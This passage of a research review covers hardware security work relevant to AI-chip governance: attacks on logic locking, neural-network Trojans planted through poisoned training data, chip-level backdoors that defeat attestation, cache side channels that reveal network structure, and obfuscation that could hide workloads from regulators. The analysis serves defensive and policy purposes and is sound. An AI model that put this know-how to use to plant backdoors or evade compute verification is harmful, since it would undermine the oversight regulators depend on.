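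The next attack came 13 months later, in July 2026. In *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, Saha, Nabeel and colleagues pointed out that each extra input is an XOR of some original inputs. The encoder is therefore a set of linear equations, which an attacker with the locked design can solve by trying enough independent inputs. They recovered the encoder exactly in every test on ten benchmark circuits. On the Arm Cortex-M0, a small commercial processor, they recovered 200 extra inputs in 110 seconds and 400 in 226 seconds.

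In another version of SCONE, the encoding happens outside the chip. Saha and colleagues showed that the extra inputs in this version don't give an attacker more combinations to search, which was their purpose. With three original inputs and two calculated from them, five wires could carry 32 patterns, but only eight are valid. This result is narrower, because they didn't recover the hidden encoding, and for some larger circuits a million random samples didn't yield enough valid inputs to confirm the pattern. They don't report recovering the locking key in either version. They also suggested a repair, adding an AND operation to each equation. It withstood the attacks they tried, but they admit it lacks a complete proof.

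SCONE's history is fairly typical of the field. In *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) observe that other researchers have challenged most locking schemes, and that attacks that don't require a working chip now dominate.

### Srivastava's work as an attacker

Srivastava has also attacked other people's designs. Some physical unclonable functions are circuits that answer a challenge, which is a string of bits, with a reply determined by their manufacturing variations. In *An Optimization-theoretic Approach for Attacking Physical Unclonable Functions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2016) tried to predict every reply after seeing only a few. They represented the manufacturing variations as numerical weights and treated the attack as an optimization problem, in which known replies limit what the weights could be. In 2018 the same four researchers combined this approach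 with side channels in *A Combined Optimization-Theoretic and Side-Channel Approach for Attacking Strong Physical Unclonable Functions*.

These attacks don't directly threaten the enclosures in the joint report, because those enclosures would use their secrets internally and wouldn't answer an outsider's challenges. But the attacks do show why "unclonable" can be misleading, since someone who can't manufacture a copy of a circuit may still be able to calculate how it will respond.

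His group's most general work on attacks, *Red Teaming Methodology for Design Obfuscation* (Liu, Akib and colleagues, 2025), criticises the field for answering each attack with a narrow defence and each defence with a narrow attack, in "a never ending flurry of activities". The researchers want to test every scheme against three attackers. One has only the disguised design, another also knows about similar designs, and the most powerful has a working chip as well. They measure security by how many different functions the disguised circuit could still have.

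They tried the first two tests on RIPPER, a University of Florida tool that replaces each logic gate with a look-up table whose contents are secret. Four two-input tables contain 16 secret bits, or 65,536 possible settings. An attacker can rule out most of these, because each table replaced a gate that used both its inputs, and only ten of the 16 possible two-input functions do. In a simple branching circuit, that leaves 10,000 combinations, and since eight combinations produce each overall function, only 1,250 distinct functions. In the other test, commercial verification software matched three disguised circuits to the correct originals in a small library. This didn't reveal their keys, but it would give an attacker a good place to start. The two Intel engineers on the team had helped to create RIPPER.

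### What carries over to AI chips

The joint report cites none of this research, so any lesson for AI governance is an inference. Logic locking resembles offline licensing because both withhold a chip's functions from anyone without the right secret or permit. But locking is mainly meant to stop a foundry from stealing a design, while a licence limits how much the owner of a working chip can use it. All copies of a locked design usually share one key, so a single leak could unlock every copy, whereas each licence is tied to a single device. A locked chip also works indefinitely once the designer has loaded the key, without metering or renewals.

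Because of these differences, we can infer almost nothing about a licence's security from Anti-SAT's mathematical guarantee. A chip checks a licence using a public key, so that step contains no secret for a SAT solver to find. The removal attacks are more relevant. Yasin and colleagues could cut out the lock without solving the problem that Xie and Srivastava had proved was hard. An owner who disabled a licensed chip's meter or throttle would get around the licence in the same way.

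Locking can't provide the missing tamper protection because it relies on such protection itself. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues note that locking research generally assumes attackers can't probe the signals inside a working chip. They justify this by citing a 2017 shield design co-authored by Shivam Bhasin, who later co-authored the joint report. The assumption may be reasonable for a study of design theft, but for AI governance the main open question is whether such shields would work against a determined owner.

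Locking might still play a supporting role by hiding the purpose of a meter or licence checker from the foundry, which would make it harder to insert a Trojan there. But this could backfire. In *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality*, Reimann, Rezunov and colleagues (2025) found that deliberately loading a wrong locking key could expose more than 70% of a circuit's encryption key. An AI chip that signs reports would contain a similar secret. The attacker must be able to change the stored locking key, which an owner with physical access might manage.

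Researchers published attacks on Anti-SAT within months and on SCONE in just over a year. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that replacing AI chips about every three years could limit the damage from a weakness, because designers could fix it in the next generation. But if attacks on commercial chips came as quickly, a weakness could be public for most of a chip's working life, and designers can't easily replace circuits in hardware they have already sold. The timing may not carry over, because Anti-SAT and SCONE were academic designs and a commercial chip in a sealed enclosure would be harder to study.

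These are reasons to test a mechanism against hostile experts before a law or treaty relies on it. The experts should have the full design, permission to bypass the lock instead of solving it, and plenty of chips to destroy, because a developer with 29,000 chips could sacrifice a few hundred to learn how to unlock the rest.

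## Security of neural networks and the chips that run them

Srivastava's group has also studied attacks on neural networks and on the chips that run them. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2022 and uses image classifiers that were small even then, so it is better evidence of which attacks are possible than of how vulnerable today's largest models are. As with logic locking, its connections to AI governance are inferences.

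### Neural Trojans

A neural Trojan is hidden malicious behaviour in a trained neural network that appears only on chosen inputs. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) considered a company that buys a trained network from a supplier. If the network recognises faces to control who can enter a building, a dishonest supplier could train it to accept a spy's face as well. The buyer would test it on employees' faces and find nothing wrong, because the buyer has no picture of the spy.

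Liu, Xie and Srivastava built a version of this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network with 300 hidden neurons on 60,000 MNIST images, plus 864 images of a 4 printed in various computer fonts and labelled with whatever digit the attacker wanted. Across ten such networks, printed 4s produced the attacker's digit 99.2% of the time. Accuracy on handwritten digits averaged 97.77%, compared with 97.97% for a clean network, a difference a buyer would hardly notice.

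They then tested three defences:

| Defence | Triggers stopped | Cost | What the buyer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | 99.8% | Rejects 12.2% of legitimate inputs | Labelled examples |
| Retraining | 94.1% | Accuracy falls by about 2 points | Labelled examples and the ability to change the network |
| Input preprocessing | 90.2% | Accuracy falls by 2.4 points | Unlabelled examples |

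For anomaly detection, they trained ten simple classifiers, one for each digit, and rejected any image that none of the ten accepted. The figures above are for decision trees; support vector machines, another common type of classifier, caught only 72.6% of the triggers. They retrained the network on another 12,000 correctly labelled handwritten digits, so that it gradually lost the hidden behaviour. For preprocessing, they passed each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because they had trained the autoencoder only on handwriting, it distorted the printed 4s enough that most of them no longer worked as triggers.

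These are good results for digits, but every defence depends on the buyer knowing what normal inputs look like. People type almost anything into a general-purpose language model, so an unusual input there is weak evidence of an attack. Customers would also probably not accept a filter that wrongly rejected one legitimate request in eight.

Backdoor research has since spread to language models and chips. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) cites a work on Trojans in plugins for large language models. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* reports that researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida have built HAMLOCK, an attack that puts half of a backdoor in the model and half in the chip.

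The 2017 experiment shows that a certificate of compute reveals little about a model. The 864 poisoned images made the training set 1.4% larger, so they would have increased the computation by roughly the same proportion. Even a perfectly accurate meter reading would have given a regulator no reason to suspect anything. Detailed workload checks that examine the training data would be more likely to catch the poisoning, though the auditor would still have to recognise the malicious examples.

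A backdoor in the chip could defeat even those checks. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a backdoor that is built entirely into the hardware of an AI accelerator and bypasses all checks on the software and the model. A chip with this backdoor could sign an accurate statement of which model it had loaded and still produce the attacker's output.

### Models that work only on authorised chips

In the Trojan study, the buyer needs protection from the supplier. Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, took the supplier's side and tried to make a stolen model useless. Their scheme works as follows:

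1. The developer chooses a secret key, which is also embedded in the chips of authorised users.
2. The developer trains the network with the key as part of its calculations, so the training process finds weights that work only in combination with that key.
3. The developer posts the finished model on a public sharing site, where anyone can download it.
4. An authorised chip applies the key as it runs the model. Other chips run the same weights without the key and get the wrong answers.

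*RBNN* (2021), which proposes a rival scheme, explains that each locked neuron's output depends on the hardware key as well as its usual input. As a simplified example, suppose a neuron adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it is negative. If the sum is 3 and one bit of the key determines whether the chip reverses its sign, a chip with the wrong bit outputs 0 instead of 3. Errors like this in many neurons would soon make the network's output meaningless.

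Unauthorised use reduced accuracy by between 73.22% and 80.17%, depending on the network and the dataset. If those are percentage points, a model that sorted images into ten classes with 90% accuracy would drop to between about 10% and 17%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues also report that the lock withstood an attack in which the thief trains the model further (fine-tuning).

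The scheme assumes that the chip can store its key securely, which many cheap devices can't. *RBNN* instead derives the key from a physical unclonable function in the device's memory. *Older and Wiser* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses circuit ageing to distinguish authorised chips without redesigning them. Its models kept nearly all of their original accuracy on authorised chips but were only 10% accurate on unauthorised ones.

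Srivastava had earlier worked on locking the processor instead of the model. The bibliography *Ankur Srivastava* lists a 2018 conference paper, "GPU obfuscation: attack and defense strategies". A doctoral dissertation he supervised probably covers the same work. According to the abstract in the University of Maryland's *Remote PhD Dissertation Defense* (2021), Abhishek Chakraborty attacked a many-core processor protected by logic locking and found an approximate key that ran applications with almost no errors. Unlike earlier attacks, this one didn't require a working chip. Chakraborty then developed locks for the processor's overall architecture, and the abstract describes these locks as highly resistant to such attacks.

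In *Emerging Opportunities and Challenges in Hardware Security*, another dissertation from the group, Liu (2020) writes that neural networks tolerate small errors, which makes it even harder for a lock to be both disruptive and secure. Locking the model avoids this problem because the developer can train it to depend heavily on the key.

A regulator could not use a locked model to control the developer who made it. *RBNN* points out that the developer has to know the key during training, so they could reproduce its effect in software and run the model on any chip, or train an unlocked version. The lock is more useful against theft. If a government had approved a model for use only in certain data centres, a thief who copied the weights would also need one of the authorised chips.

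### How a chip can reveal a network's design

A model kept on a secure server may still leak information through side channels, which are unintended signals such as timing, power use, memory access or emissions. Liu's dissertation describes GANRED, an attack that works out a neural network's structure from how it uses a processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Programs running on the same processor usually share part of the cache.

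The attacker runs a program on the same server as the victim's network. The program fills one section of the cache with its own data, waits briefly and measures how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means another program, presumably the victim's network, has pushed some of the data out. Repeating this thousands of times produces a trace of the network's activity.

The attacker then builds a network of their own, one layer at a time. They try every plausible design for the first layer, record a trace for each, and keep the one that matches the victim's trace for longest. They also check that the match lasts as long as such a layer should take to run, which rules out false matches. They then repeat the process for the next layer.

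Searching one layer at a time keeps the number of trials manageable. For a convolutional layer, which scans an image with small filters, Liu allowed filter widths from 1 to 11, with 32 possible depths and two step sizes, for a total of 704 combinations. A network with 16 such layers would require about 11,000 trials, compared with about 10<sup>45</sup> for testing every combination across all 16 layers.

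Liu reports that GANRED recovered the exact structure of each network it was tried on, including the well-known image classifiers AlexNet and members of the VGG family. An earlier cache attack had narrowed one VGG network down to 16 possible designs, but it required the attacker and victim to share program code in memory. GANRED doesn't require shared code, queries to the victim's network, or physical access to the server. It doesn't reveal the weights, which are the most valuable part of a model, but knowing the structure makes them easier to extract by other means.

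GANRED targets the cache of an ordinary processor, so it doesn't directly show that an AI accelerator would leak similarly. But GPUs have side channels too. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues showed that one program on a GPU could infer internal parameters of a neural network that another program was using. Srivastava co-wrote a survey of side-channel attacks on neural networks in 2022. A later survey, *SoK* by Potluri and Koushanfar, reports significant progress over seven years in recovering models from the hardware that runs them.

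These attacks threaten the confidentiality that verification schemes promise. Detailed workload checks would run an auditor's program on the same hardware as the developer's model, giving the auditor a position close to that of the GANRED attacker. Liu notes that neural networks running inside trusted execution environments such as Intel's SGX were also vulnerable to cache attacks. A developer who knew this would have a technical reason to refuse an inspection, particularly if the inspector worked for a rival state.

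### Hiding the memory traffic

Liu's dissertation also sets out a defence for networks whose memory accesses an attacker can observe. It probably corresponds to a 2019 conference paper by Srivastava's group with nearly the same title. The defence combines an oblivious shuffle, which rearranges stored data so that an observer cannot follow it from one layer to the next, with randomised memory addresses and dummy accesses meant to mislead. These measures add work, and even a small slowdown would be expensive on a large training cluster. Liu wrote in 2020 that nobody had an effective countermeasure to cache-based attacks, so the defence was not complete.

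Defences like this could also make a chip's activity harder for regulators to classify. Workload classification works only if different computations leave different traces, and GANRED is evidence that they do, at least for small networks on ordinary processors. A regulator would have trouble telling whether a developer added shuffling and dummy accesses to keep out spies or to avoid classification. Signed totals from a secure meter would avoid much of this problem because they don't depend on the pattern of activity.

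### DynaMarks

A thief can also copy a model without attacking the hardware, by sending it many inputs, recording its outputs and training a new model to imitate them. Locking a model to authorised chips doesn't prevent this, because anyone who owns such a chip can query the model as often as they like. *DynaMarks* (Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues, 2022) points out this weakness in the group's own 2020 scheme. It proposes a watermark that carries over into the copy and helps the owner prove where it came from.

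An image classifier usually gives a probability for each possible label. When the top label has a probability above 0.9, DynaMarks moves a random amount between 0.01 and 0.19 from it to another label, chosen using secret odds. The top label keeps at least 0.71 and no other label can exceed 0.29, so the model's prediction never changes. Accuracy was identical with and without the watermark on all three test datasets.

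A model trained on these altered probabilities picks up the same slight distortions. To test a suspect model, the owner divides the distance between its outputs and the original model's by the distance between its outputs and the watermarked version's. A ratio above 1 indicates a copy. Independently trained models scored between 0.19 and 0.58. Copies scored at least 1.58, even when the thief averaged 100 answers to each query, removed a tenth of the copy's connections or used a different network design.

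The tests were fairly limited. Each dataset had only ten classes, Chakraborty and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results, and they left attempts to overwrite the watermark for future work. The University of Maryland's *Hardware Security* describes some of its researchers' watermarking as "tamper proof", which would be too strong a description of DynaMarks. A thief could also avoid the watermark in a fairly obvious way, by recording only the top label, which the watermark never changes, and ignoring the probabilities. According to earlier research cited in the DynaMarks paper, this takes 50 to 100 times as many queries, which might not deter someone who owns the device.

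A watermark of this kind could help a regulator trace a model copied from an approved one, but it would reveal nothing about a model a developer had trained in secret.

### The Secure Edge project

Srivastava's most relevant current project is about GPUs themselves. In September 2024, US officials announced funding for five projects run by the Midwest Microelectronics Consortium, including one called "Secure Edge Project: Validated GPU Based Secure Processing Module". Northrop Grumman leads the team, with Srivastava's group as a co-investigator. The other partners are Nvidia, the research organisation Battelle and the chip company NHanced Semiconductors.

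The project aims to build validated security measures into next-generation GPUs. In the University of Maryland's announcement, Srivastava said that conventional security measures target ordinary processors, while "increasingly it's GPUs that are processing the heavy duty computational workload". He wanted to make GPUs more secure while keeping the added costs low. The five projects together received over $31 million for the first year, out of a proposed $130 million over four years, plus $29 million in cost sharing. The university did not give Secure Edge's share, and neither the announcement nor its November 2024 account of the project includes technical results or a completion date.

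Nvidia's involvement makes the project more relevant to AI governance than Srivastava's academic prototypes, because security features developed with defence funding could eventually reach the company's commercial AI chips. The announcements don't commit Nvidia to that, however, or specify what attacks the GPUs should withstand. Military equipment can be captured, so the designers may have to plan for an enemy who has the chip in a laboratory. Protection against that enemy could also work against an owner who wants to falsify a meter's readings. If the designers are mainly concerned with malicious software or dishonest manufacturers, the results will be much less useful for verification.
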